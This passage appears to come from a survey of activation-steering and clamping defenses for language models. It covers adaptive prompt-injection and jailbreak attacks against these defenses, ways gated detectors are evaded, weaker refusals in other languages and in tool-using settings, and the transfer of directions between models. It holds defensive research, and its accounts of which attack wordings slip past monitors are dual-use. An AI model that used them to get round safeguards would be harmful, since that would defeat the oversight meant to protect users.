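| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

These attacks are fixed, but Russinovich also ran AutoDojo, which repeatedly rewrites each injection against the live defended agent. The defense cut AutoDojo's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. On gpt-oss-20b, the starting prompts alone succeeded 14.7% of the time, so six rounds of rewriting added fairly little, though more rounds might have added more.

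In the hardest test of CounterSteer, the attacker had the exact vector and its strength and could optimize against the defended model, but only 2 of 52 attempts succeeded. This is much better than SaP's result as a detector, though the attacks and tasks were different. CounterSteer plausibly did better because it has no detection threshold, so an attacker cannot switch it off by finding text that reads as normal.

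CounterSteer is weak against parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the tool call the user wanted but with the attacker's content, such as a different account number. Russinovich searched for attack wordings that worked on gpt-oss-20b and found one for 13 of 18 test cases with CounterSteer, compared with all 18 without it. For attacks that made the agent call a tool of the attacker's choosing, he found one for only 3 of 18 cases with CounterSteer. CounterSteer did reduce the share of individual parameter manipulation attempts that succeeded, from 70.8% to 30.3%.

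The most successful attacks were worded as bland corrections, with none of the commanding language in the examples used to find the direction. Russinovich traced the problem to where the model decides whether to adopt the attacker's value. Probes on the injected text could barely predict that decision, but probes at the point where the model wrote the value could. By then the instruction had passed into the model's own reasoning, which CounterSteer doesn't edit. Steering that reasoning as well made no detectable difference in one test (4 successes in 65 against 5 in 65).

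A cap on the same direction would probably do even worse here. If a bland instruction has a low projection, a cap leaves its activations unchanged, whereas an added vector still shifts them. Russinovich lists text optimized for a low projection among the attacks he did not test, and this would be the most important attack to test against a clamp. He has released the fitted directions, so repeating the experiments with a cap instead of the subtraction should be fairly easy.

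When gpt-oss-20b had to reason about the steered text, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and its instruction following by 15.2. On the agent tasks, some random vectors of the same size reduced utility at least as much as the steering vector did, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the vector's size rather than its direction. Only gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B went through most of the adaptive tests, and Gemma and GLM went through none.

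### Gated defenses

Gating is meant to avoid these drawbacks by editing activations only when a detector is triggered, but an attacker can then try to evade the detector. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) compared constant steering with three gated or input-dependent methods, including CAST, on seven models and five kinds of attack. In November, however, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code had left the empirical results unsupported, so the reported attack rates and the ranking of the methods are not reliable.

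Mitra makes a theoretical argument that does not depend on those experiments. If a defense decides whether to act by checking how closely an activation at one layer resembles benign ones, an attack whose activations look benign will pass, even if the defense checks again at every token. The same reasoning applies to a clamp, because its threshold determines whether it acts. The argument nearly restates how such a defense is defined, and it does not show that these attacks exist. The full-knowledge attacks on SaP and HiddenDetect are better evidence that they do.

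JBShield is another gated defense, and its developers reported that no adaptive attack succeeded against it. But *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) points out that they did not describe their attack in detail and that no code for it was public, so outsiders could not judge whether it failed only because it was weak.

A gated defense can fail even when its gate detects the attack. Russinovich built a version of AGRI, a defense that inserts a warning-like passage into the model's reasoning when a probe detects an injection. On gpt-oss-20b, it held the AutoDojo attacker to a 14.3% success rate, slightly better than CounterSteer's 17.5%, but kept only 78.0% of normal utility. In many of the successful attacks, the model followed the injection even though the probe had detected it and the passage was in place, so a better detector would not have helped.

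### Training the model to ignore the attack

Developers who can retrain a model have another option. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, fine-tuned five reasoning models so that a disguised harmful request produces nearly the same activations as the plain request, which the model already refuses. Training minimizes the following, summed over every layer and over the last few tokens before the answer:

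‖h(disguised request) − h₀(plain request)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the original model and h from the model in training. The tokens are formatting markers, typically about six, that are identical in both prompts. Unlike a clamp, the loss covers the whole activation, including the perpendicular part. But training on this loss does not guarantee that the activations will stay close to their targets, and a new kind of attack could still move them.

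Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time on the undefended models. Against activation consistency training, their jailbreak success rate fell to near zero on three of the five models. The defense was weaker against prompt injection, and it largely failed on Gemma-4-E4B. The defended models' MMLU scores stayed within a few points of the originals'.

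They also compared activation training with output consistency training, which teaches the model to give the same answer to both versions of a request. For prompt injection in GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. The trained attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training. A comparison using only those fixed attacks would therefore have favored the less robust method, and almost all the evidence on clamps comes from fixed prompts.

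The attackers searched for successful prompts by learning from model answers, without direct access to the models' gradients. Shah and colleagues note that attacks with such access might succeed. The method is therefore hard to rank against CounterSteer, which was tested against an attacker with full knowledge, but on different tasks.

The trained model may also provide better directions for clamping. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between its activations and those of the original Qwen3-8B, then added the result to the original model's activations. As they increased the steering strength, the model refused more jailbreaks. False refusals stayed near zero at moderate strengths and reached about 21% at the highest. Shah and colleagues did not run the adaptive attackers against the steered model, so it is unclear whether steering gives it the robustness that training did. Clamping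 activations to a minimum along this direction would be a natural experiment.

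## Whether a bound holds in other languages and settings

Nearly all the directions and thresholds described so far came from English conversations. A deployed clamp will also be applied when people write in Bengali or Swahili, and when the model acts as an agent that calls tools instead of chatting. For the clamp to work in these settings, its direction must still separate wanted from unwanted behavior, and its threshold must still fall between the two, which it may not do even if the direction is right.

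### Right direction, wrong threshold

Suppose that ordinary English answers have projections between 8 and 12 along some direction and that role-playing answers have projections between 2 and 6. A developer sets a floor at 7. In two other languages the direction works just as well, but all the projections are 10 higher or 10 lower:

| Language | Ordinary answers | Role-play | Effect of a floor at 7 |
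|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 to 12 | 2 to 6 | Raises only the role-play |
| Language A | 18 to 22 | 12 to 16 | None |
| Language B | −2 to 2 | −8 to −4 | Raises everything to 7 |

The floor gives no protection in language A. In language B it erases the difference between role-play and ordinary answers along this direction.

One repair is to move the floor with the average. If ordinary answers have an average projection of m in English and m_L in language L, the new floor is:

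τ_L = τ + (m_L − m)

This gives 17 for language A and −3 for language B. The code would then have to identify the language, and it isn't clear what the code should do when a conversation mixes two. A floor on the cosine, like the one Kutsyk and Zieliński used in training, would correct for activations being longer in one language than another, but not for a shift like this one. Changing the task can cause the same problem, which is why Meek and colleagues had to choose new thresholds when they moved from code to ordinary writing.

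### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, November 2026) examines both the direction and the threshold of the clamp on character. Yoo and colleagues built a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, one of the two models that Lu and colleagues clamped. They used 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions, and had GPT-5.6 Sol translate them. The smaller set was good enough in English, where its axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one.

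At the model's middle layer, the cosine between the English axis and the axes extracted in other languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate extractions had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Extraction is therefore noisier in Swahili, but this explains little of Swahili's low cosine with English. If the two languages shared one true axis, the cosine between their extracted axes would still be about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. Poor translation could explain some of the rest, since no native speakers checked the prompts.

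The axes were more similar to the English one in languages with more text on the web. As a rough measure of the amount of text, Yoo and colleagues used each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. The axes for languages with more than 1% of the pages had an average cosine similarity of 0.846 with the English axis, compared with 0.577 for languages with less than 0.1%. The correlation was 0.77 across all 30 languages. Similarity to English vocabulary did not account for the correlation, but the number of tokens a language needs per character accounted for part of it.

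The axis was also shorter in languages with little web text, so ordinary answers and role-play lie closer together, leaving less room for a threshold between them. Using the English direction reduces that room further. If the averages for ordinary answers and role-play were 6 units apart along Swahili's own axis, they would be about 2.3 units apart (6 × 0.378) along the English one. The problem is probably somewhat smaller at layers 46 to 53, where the clamp acts, because the gap between languages with much and little web text narrows in later layers.

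Yoo and colleagues checked the threshold by projecting each language's average default activation onto the English axis at those eight layers and subtracting the English threshold. English was above the threshold, while the other 30 languages were below it, and those with the least web text were furthest below. A clamp set on English would therefore alter ordinary answers in all 30, much as in language B. This is a prediction from the geometry, and Yoo and colleagues did not test it by running the clamp.

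Lu and colleagues placed the floor close to the average English answer, so a language with only a slightly lower average falls below it. The count of 30 out of 30 is therefore less informative than how far each language falls below the floor. In a language far below it, the clamp would push nearly every token toward the assistant. This might make the model safer in Swahili than in English while lowering the quality of its ordinary answers by an unknown amount. Running translated jailbreaks and benchmarks once with the English floor and once with a floor set for each language would measure both effects.

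Yoo and colleagues suggest that a low default projection means the model is already closer to role-play in that language. It could also reflect the language itself, since activations encode which language the text is in. To test their explanation, they measured how far jailbroken answers lay from each language's default state along the English axis. The distance averaged 8.0% of a typical activation's length in languages with much web text and 5.7% in those with little, which fits their explanation. But the two groups contained only two and three languages, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

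They did test added vectors, using a well-known persona jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Qwen gave clear, useful help 51.1% of the time without steering and 22.9% when steered toward the assistant. The language the axis came from made little difference. When they steered away from the assistant, a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English axis. When they steered toward it, the own-language axis did slightly better at every strength, but the difference was statistically clear at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points.

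The English direction seems usable in other languages despite the low cosine similarities, though the gap in Swahili could be larger than the average over nine languages. The result is not evidence about the threshold, because adding a vector doesn't involve one.

Chinese is an exception to the link with web text. Its axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English axis, but its default state is closer to the assistant end of the English axis than any other non-English language's. A clamp for Chinese may therefore need a new direction more than a new threshold. Yoo and colleagues speculate that Qwen's Chinese developer trained the model to follow political rules in Chinese, and that this made rule-following part of its assistant character in that language. The overall trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, though they were weaker in Llama.

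### Why refusal directions look more alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and found that the refusal directions in all 14, including English, were approximately parallel. Removing the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in every language, and removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

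The choice of languages explains part of the disagreement with the Assistant Axis study. Most of the 14 have plenty of text online. Yoo and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.846 for such languages, which could reasonably be called "approximately parallel". Yoruba was the only one with very few resources. To see whether Yoruba was unusual, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests.

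| Language | No edit | English direction removed | Own direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 96% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 72% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 92% | 43% |

The model behaves much the same in Belarusian as in English, and the refusal directions for the two languages are nearly parallel. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model rarely refuses, and the directions derived from those languages are useless for controlling refusal. Removing the Bashkir direction even made the model comply less. The English direction partly worked in both languages. A direction derived from the user's own language is therefore not always better than the English one, especially when there are few refusals to derive it from.

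The Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to it at layers 20 to 25. A clamp at a single layer could miss the signal in both languages.

The studies probably also disagree because they measured activations at different tokens. Wang and colleagues used the formatting tokens that follow a request, which are identical in every language. The Assistant Axis averages over the words of the answer, which differ between languages. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Ivanova also used formatting tokens. Extracting both directions from the same tokens, in one model and one set of languages, would show how much the choice of tokens matters.

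The choice of prompts may matter too. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, so their directions describe refusals that work. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, kept all the harmful prompts in their study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the difference in means between harmful and safe prompts in each language and measured how much of the English one survived. If r is the English difference and r_L the difference in language L, the share retained is:

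(r · r_L) / (r · r)

The gap between harmful and safe prompts along r was below 10% of the English gap in nearly every combination of language and model, and sometimes negative. If harmful English prompts were 10 units above safe ones, harmful Hausa prompts would be less than 1 unit above safe Hausa ones, and no threshold could separate the two well. These figures describe activations at one layer and don't show how often the models refused.

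Swahili in a Llama model was the exception, with 27% retained. Harmful Swahili prompts lay in the right direction from safe ones, but the projections were negative, so a threshold taken from English could easily be in the wrong place.

Parallel directions are also not enough for a clamp to work if harmful and harmless prompts overlap. Wang and colleagues found that the two groups were less distinct in other languages than in English. Suppose each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If their averages are 5 apart, a threshold halfway between them puts 0.6% of prompts on the wrong side. If the averages are 2 apart, it misplaces 16%, however well the developer has chosen it.

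### Refusal when a model uses tools

A change of setting can also move a threshold. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues gave eight open models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of misuse by agents, both as conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. The models refused 72.5 to 99.8% of the requests in conversation, but only 9.6 to 79.4% when they had tools and an instruction to use them. Refusals fell most in Llama 3.1 8B, from 94.1% to 9.6%.

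Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect by itself. Showing it the tools but asking for an answer in prose produced 35 to 88% of the fall. Part of the gap may come from how the results were measured, since a language model judged the conversations while a program checked for harmful tool calls.

The models still represented harm in tool requests. A harm direction built from conversations ranked a random harmful tool request above a harmless one 76 to 91% of the time. But this direction differed from the one built from tool requests. Their cosine similarity was 0.22 to 0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for two estimates from the same setting.

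Most requests also had a lower projection onto the harm direction in tool form than in chat. The shift was no larger than the shift along a random direction, so it seems to be a side effect of a very different prompt. If a clamp's threshold were set from chat, the shift would still make a floor on this projection act on more tokens than intended and a cap on fewer.

The same projection can lead to different behavior when a model has tools, and correcting the direction and the threshold would not solve this. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, models refused 43 to 98 percentage points less often with tools than in conversation at matched readings. For example, a model might refuse in chat once the harm projection passes 2, but with tools only once it passes 6. A floor at 3 would trigger refusals in chat without stopping a harmful tool call. Raising the floor to 7 would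 stop the call, but the model would refuse everything in chat. A developer could switch between two floors, since software can usually detect when a model has tools, but would then need a way to keep the higher floor from blocking harmless tool requests.

Refusals were also easier to break when the model had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in conversation and with tools, and used software to optimize a string of characters added to the end of each. Within 40 steps, this broke 83 to 100% of the tool refusals in two Qwen and two Llama models, compared with 0 to 25% of the conversational ones. Each model was tested on only 8 to 12 requests, but the gap is large. They did not test a clamp in either setting.

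### Kinds of model left out

Lu and colleagues did not test their clamp on a model reasoning at length. Reasoning models may need a different threshold because their reasoning does not have to sound like an assistant talking to a user, so a floor calibrated on finished answers could act on much of it. Meek and colleagues tested caps that did act on a model's reasoning, but those caps targeted cheating, so it is still unclear how a floor on character would affect reasoning.

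Both models that Lu and colleagues clamped are dense, meaning every token passes through all of the model's weights. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. The router's output depends on the activation, so even a small edit by a clamp could send a token to different experts and change the result abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, Rodríguez and colleagues found the same kind of fall in refusals as in dense models, but their analysis of individual neurons did not carry over straightforwardly. CounterSteer's added vector worked on gpt-oss-20b, so such models can be edited, but as of early December 2026 no one appears to have published a test of a clamp on one.

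The same is true of the leading commercial systems. Outsiders can't edit the activations of a model whose weights are secret, and any tests the companies have run remain private. Persona drift does occur in these systems, and *ContextEcho* found strong and weak drifters among both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Compacting a long conversation's history did not reliably reset the drift, but a one-time "anchor" largely restored the assistant's manner without access to activations. Only the developers of those models could compare the anchor with a clamp.

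## Whether directions carry over between model families

In a new language, a clamp still runs on the model its developer designed it for. In a new model, the numbers that make up the direction may not mean anything. Researchers use the word "transfer" for four different claims about directions:

- The recipe transfers if the same prompts and the same averaging produce a working direction in each model.
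- The ordering transfers if the directions found in two models rank the same concepts in about the same order.
- The direction transfers by translation if a map fitted between two models turns one model's direction into a working direction in the other.
- The vector transfers unchanged if someone can copy its numbers from one model into the other.

The evidence is strongest for the recipe. Copying generally fails, and the reason it fails also explains how translation works.

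### Copying the numbers

Copying is often impossible because models differ in width. An activation has 5,120 numbers in Qwen 3 32B and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Two models of equal width have different coordinate systems. In a toy model, for example, a behavior might have the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). Someone could build a second model by rotating every activation a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and adjusting all the matrices to match. The two models would give identical answers, but the direction in the second would be (−0.8, 0.6). Its inner product with v is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so a clamp that used the copied vector would measure something unrelated to the behavior. With 4,096 dimensions and a random rotation, the cosine between the copied vector and the right one would typically be about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

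Most language models rescale each activation before a block reads it. As Murphy and Brostow (2026) explain in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, the only changes to the activations that the matrices in such a model can compensate for, leaving its behavior the same, are rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. Without normalization, the matrices could also compensate for stretching or skewing. Rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve the angles between directions within a model, so it makes sense to compare those angles across models.

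A direction extracted from one model can work in another model with a common origin. A chat model starts from the weights of a base model, and further training seems to leave the meaning of directions largely unchanged. Lu and colleagues extracted the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it, unchanged, to the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and sampled 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering toward the assistant made both models more likely to describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to describe religious or spiritual callings. The models also called themselves friendly and helpful more often. The axis evidently builds on characters that the models had learned before any chat training.

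Directions can also carry over between fine-tuned versions of the same model. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, cites 2025 work by Soligo and colleagues, who took a direction from one fine-tuned version of a Qwen 2.5 model and used it to remove misbehavior from other versions. A developer who updates a model may therefore be able to keep a clamp's direction, though the projections could shift enough to require a new threshold.

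### Repeating the recipe

Difference-in-means works in most models that researchers have tried. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, extracted a refusal direction from each of 11 chat models in five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Adding a model's own direction made ten of the 11 refuse at least half of a set of harmless prompts. The exception was Mistral 7B, which had refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, so there was little refusal to extract a direction from. Lu and colleagues' method for extracting the Assistant Axis also worked in all three models they studied.

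To check whether the recipe finds the same thing each time, Lu and colleagues computed the cosine between each role vector and each principal component of a model's persona space. Each component then has a list of scores, one per role, and the lists from two models can be correlated even though the models have different coordinates.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and either of the others |
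|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | near zero |

The first component, which runs from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, ranks roles almost identically in all three models. The later components differ between models. Qwen's second component runs from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, while Gemma's runs from informal roles to systematic ones. A clamp on the assistant character is therefore much more likely to have a counterpart in another model family than a clamp on a finer personality trait.

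These correlations are for the first component, not the Assistant Axis. The default assistant also differs between models. The traits closest to it include "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" in Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama. The same clamping method would keep each model close to its own developer's idea of an assistant.

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) compared directions for ten behaviors and topics, including refusal, sycophancy and math. Kim and Han ran 300 "anchor" prompts through every model and subtracted the average anchor activation from each anchor's activation. They then took each direction's cosine with the results, which gave a list of 300 numbers they could compare across models. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the lists for the same behavior had an average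 cosine of 0.79. Between Gemma and the others, the average was only 0.19, and some directions pointed the opposite way. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to make the families agree as much as possible, so 0.79 is probably an overestimate.

The result for Gemma is hard to reconcile with the role rankings, where its ranking on the first component closely matched those of the other two models. The comparison method may explain the discrepancy. If a few very large values dominate Gemma's activations, every anchor will look alike and the cosines will be uninformative. Methods that fit a map to Gemma do better in the next experiments.

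### Translating a direction

Suppose a developer has a direction v in model A and wants the corresponding one in model B. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models and record an activation from each, which gives a pair (aᵢ, bᵢ) for every text.
2. Fit a map that predicts b from a.
3. Apply the map to v and rescale the result to length one.

Ridge regression, a common choice for the second step, finds the matrix W and offset c that minimize:

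Σ ‖Waᵢ + c − bᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The last term penalizes large entries in W, which keeps the map from fitting noise. Another choice is an orthogonal map, which may only rotate or reflect the activations. The offset drops out in the third step because v is a difference between two averages:

(Wa₁ + c) − (Wa₂ + c) = W(a₁ − a₂)

Sadeghi and Becker point out that this is the right way to carry a steering direction but not a probe. A probe w turns an activation of model A into a score, w · a. To get the same score from model B, one needs a map in the other direction, a ≈ Mb + c′. Substituting gives:

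w · a ≈ (Mᵀw) · b + a constant

The translated probe is Mᵀw, while the translated steering direction is Wv. Even if w and v are the same vector in model A, their translations generally differ in model B. This complicates clamping, which normally uses one vector both to measure the activation and to edit it. A developer could use Mᵀw to test the threshold and Wv to make the edit, or fit a rotation between the models, which translates probes and steering directions the same way.

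A rotation can carry directions between model families nearly as well as an unrestricted linear map. Murphy and Brostow took directions that promote single words, fitted a rotation on 6,000 of them, and used it to carry 300 others between models from different families. They then compared side effects, such as "puppy" becoming more likely when a model is pushed toward "dog". In late layers, the side effects of the carried vector had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vector, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map. When they shuffled the word pairs before fitting, the correlation was zero or below. They tested only base models and single words, so the result is little evidence about whether directions for refusal or character carry over.

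*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) compared several maps for carrying directions from Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.1 8B. The directions came from Gemma's labeled sparse autoencoder features and covered ten concepts, such as gardening and video games. Each direction's score was how much it raised the share of texts about its concept, as a percentage of the largest possible rise. Averaged over five layers, Llama's own directions scored 37.8 and those carried by a rotation scored 32.2. The gap was 14 points at layer 19, where steering with Llama's own directions worked best. Directions carried by linear regression scored 4.6, hardly better than random directions at 2.5.

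The regression result probably reflects that particular fit more than linear maps in general. In a related test, the regression did well with 10,000 texts but got steadily worse as the number of texts grew, and with 500,000 it almost never found the right feature. Others have had much better results with ridge regression.

### When any push will do

A direction carried over from another model can change behavior for reasons unrelated to what it represents. Syed tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave more widely. He fine-tuned four small models, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, to write insecure code. The models then also put code into answers to non-programming questions, and Syed counted how often this happened across 115 prompts.

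Syed found that subtracting a model's own misalignment direction lowered the number of misaligned answers by 21 to 51. He then used ridge regression to map each direction into the other three models, and 6 of the 12 mapped directions lowered the number by 13 to 46. None of these six effects was specific to the direction, because random or perpendicular vectors of the same length worked about as well. Syed counted a direction as specific only if it did more than twice as well as every control, including vectors from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. By the same test, the models' own directions were specific in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and borderline in Gemma.

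The length of the carried vectors may explain this. Syed's formulas do not rescale a vector after mapping it, so a carried vector could be much longer than the model's own, and a long enough vector in any direction might break the habit. Gemma's and Qwen's directions carried over best, and fine-tuning had also moved those models' activations furthest relative to their normal spread. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Rescaling every carried vector to the length of the model's own direction would test it.

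Without controls, Syed's experiment would have looked like a clear success. Weak baselines cause similar problems in other studies. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal that tested directions carried over from other models. These had the intended effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. Agarwal found no significant advantage for the carried-over directions.

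### The texts used to fit the map

Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest test, covering all 110 ordered pairs of their 11 models. They used ridge regression to map a refusal direction and a sentiment probe from one model to another, and varied the texts used to fit the map. They built the carried directions without labels from the receiving model. The table shows how much of the receiving model's own refusal effect the carried direction reproduced, and how accurately the carried probe classified movie reviews. The receiving models' own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy.

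| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal effect reproduced | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems only | 2% | 57.5% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the task itself | 102% | 89.6% |
| None (random direction) | 1% | 52.2% |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough to reach 102%. Model family and size made little difference. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters steered one with 70 billion as well as the larger model's own direction did. The random controls had almost no effect, so this is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than Syed's.

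The texts matter because a map learns nothing about directions in which they don't vary. Suppose that the activations have a total squared spread of s along some part of the direction. If the two models correspond linearly, ridge regression keeps this fraction of that part:

s / (s + λ)

With λ = 1, a part with a spread of 9 keeps 90% of its size, while a part with a spread of 0.1 keeps only 9%. Because ordinary questions contain few harmful requests, much of the refusal direction has a small spread and shrinks. A label-free score based on this shrinkage tracked how well directions carried over in more than 16,000 runs.

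For the Assistant Axis, this suggests fitting the map on role-played answers as well as ordinary ones. But a developer with those texts could compute the axis directly in the new model. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about refusal, where the prompts that improve the map are the same kind that define the direction. Lu and colleagues took a similar approach with Gemma's base model, feeding it the chat model's role-played answers and computing the components from the base model's activations. Reusing the answers avoids generating about 330,000 new ones (276 characters, including the default, × 1,200 answers each) and requires no map.

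### Detecting and steering after the move

Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering on the same pairs of models, using a translation method suited to each kind of direction. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's own above-chance score. Transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

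Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the models' own probes were nearly perfect and losses are hard to see when scores are near the ceiling. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79% and still did better in 9 of 12 cases. The maps may also have made steering less effective. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on Wikipedia sentences, and the maps predicted activations much less well on the test texts than on other Wikipedia text. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that adding a few relevant prompts would have helped.

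In other studies, directions carried over between models could still detect a concept even where they failed to steer. Puri and colleagues used linear regression to carry directions over to Llama, where they ranked texts about a concept above others 73 to 77% of the time but steered hardly better than random directions. The ranking and steering tests used different parts of each layer. Syed's carried directions separated misaligned activations from normal ones with accuracy ranging from 90% for Gemma to Ministral down to 23% for Qwen to Gemma. Chance is 50%, so 23% means the direction mostly pointed the wrong way. A cap along a reversed direction would change the normal activations and not the misaligned ones.

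Kim and Han had more success with both. They averaged the directions from several models in anchor coordinates and rebuilt the result in a model they had left out. Classifiers trained on the other models ranked pairs correctly 95% of the time on average when the left-out model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 74% when it was Gemma. In Mistral, moving from strong steering against refusal to strong steering toward it raised the refusal rate by 22 to 46 percentage points, depending on the prompts, while a random vector had almost no effect.

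Directions don't always carry over, even between two sizes of one model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors that make a model answer in another language. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for common ones.

### A threshold and layers for the new model

A search found no study that transferred a clamp from one model to another. The experiments above transferred probes, vectors to add, or directions to ablate. Unlike a clamp, none of these needs a threshold to determine how far to edit each token.

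In principle, a map can carry a threshold too. Suppose that model B's activations are a rotated copy of model A's, k times as long and shifted by c, so that b = kRa + c. If u = Rv is the carried direction, then the projection in model B is:

u · b = k(v · a) + u · c

The new threshold is therefore kτ + u · c. The offset affects the threshold, although it cancels when one carries over a direction. For example, if k = 2 and u · c = −3, a threshold of 7 becomes 11. Real maps are much less exact. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained only 48 to 70% of the variation in activations on Wikipedia text and 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so a carried-over threshold could easily be wrong.

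Armstrong and colleagues came closest to transferring a threshold between models, using a sentiment probe. They mapped positive and negative reviews into the new model and set the cutoff halfway between the two averages. When the map was built using relevant texts, the probe was as accurate as the new model's own probe. This is encouraging, but the probe makes one decision at the end of each review, whereas a clamp's threshold must work for every token.

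Measuring projections in the new model is simpler and avoids the map's errors. Lu and colleagues did this for Qwen and Llama, and the same percentile worked best in both. The rule for setting the threshold may therefore carry over even though the threshold itself does not, but this evidence comes from only two models. Russinovich also fitted CounterSteer's vector and strength to each model separately.

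A steering strength tuned on one model family can be wrong for another, even when it is expressed as a multiple of each model's typical activation length. Armstrong and colleagues measured strength this way, and the smallest strength they tried that made a model refuse half of the harmless prompts ranged from 0.1 in Gemma 2 27B to 0.8 in the largest Llama and Qwen models. A developer who used Gemma's setting in Llama would probably see little effect, while using Llama's setting in Gemma would make the steering eight times stronger than needed.

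The layers also need to be chosen again for each model. The simplest rule is to use the same relative depth, which would put Qwen's clamp at about layers 58 to 66 in Llama. Lu and colleagues chose layers 56 to 71 after a search, so the rule would start at about the right layer but stop too early. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a network to learn which layers correspond in 42 ordered pairs of seven models, as described in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Layers mostly matched in order of depth, but each layer in one model corresponded to a band of neighboring layers in the other. Limiting each layer to one match made the alignment worse, and pairs that included Gemma aligned least well.

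A clamp on several layers needs a separate direction for each layer. When Armstrong and colleagues ablated a single refusal direction carried over from another model at every layer, it worked 82% as well as the model's own direction. When they used a separate map for each layer, the carried-over directions matched the model's own layer-by-layer directions.

Sudakov and colleagues' steering procedure suggests a way to move a whole clamp between models. They mapped the new model's activations into the old model, applied the old model's edit there, and mapped the resulting change back. This suppressed refusals more effectively than the other maps they tried. A hallucination probe moved in the same way ranked pairs correctly only 66 to 69% of the time. If the edit were a clamp, its threshold would still apply in the old model, where the developer calibrated it, but errors in the map could make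 the clamp act on the wrong tokens. The researchers also mapped only the last token of each prompt, whereas a clamp would need the map at every token.

A direct test would take fairly little work, since Lu and colleagues have released their code and settings. One could transfer the Assistant Axis from Qwen to Llama and run the 1,100 persona jailbreaks and the four benchmarks on three versions of Llama: one with its own clamp, one with the transferred axis and a threshold measured in Llama, and one with both the axis and the threshold transferred. Comparing these with a fourth version, clamped along a random direction with a threshold chosen to edit the same number of tokens by the same amount, would show whether the transferred axis does more than disturb the model.
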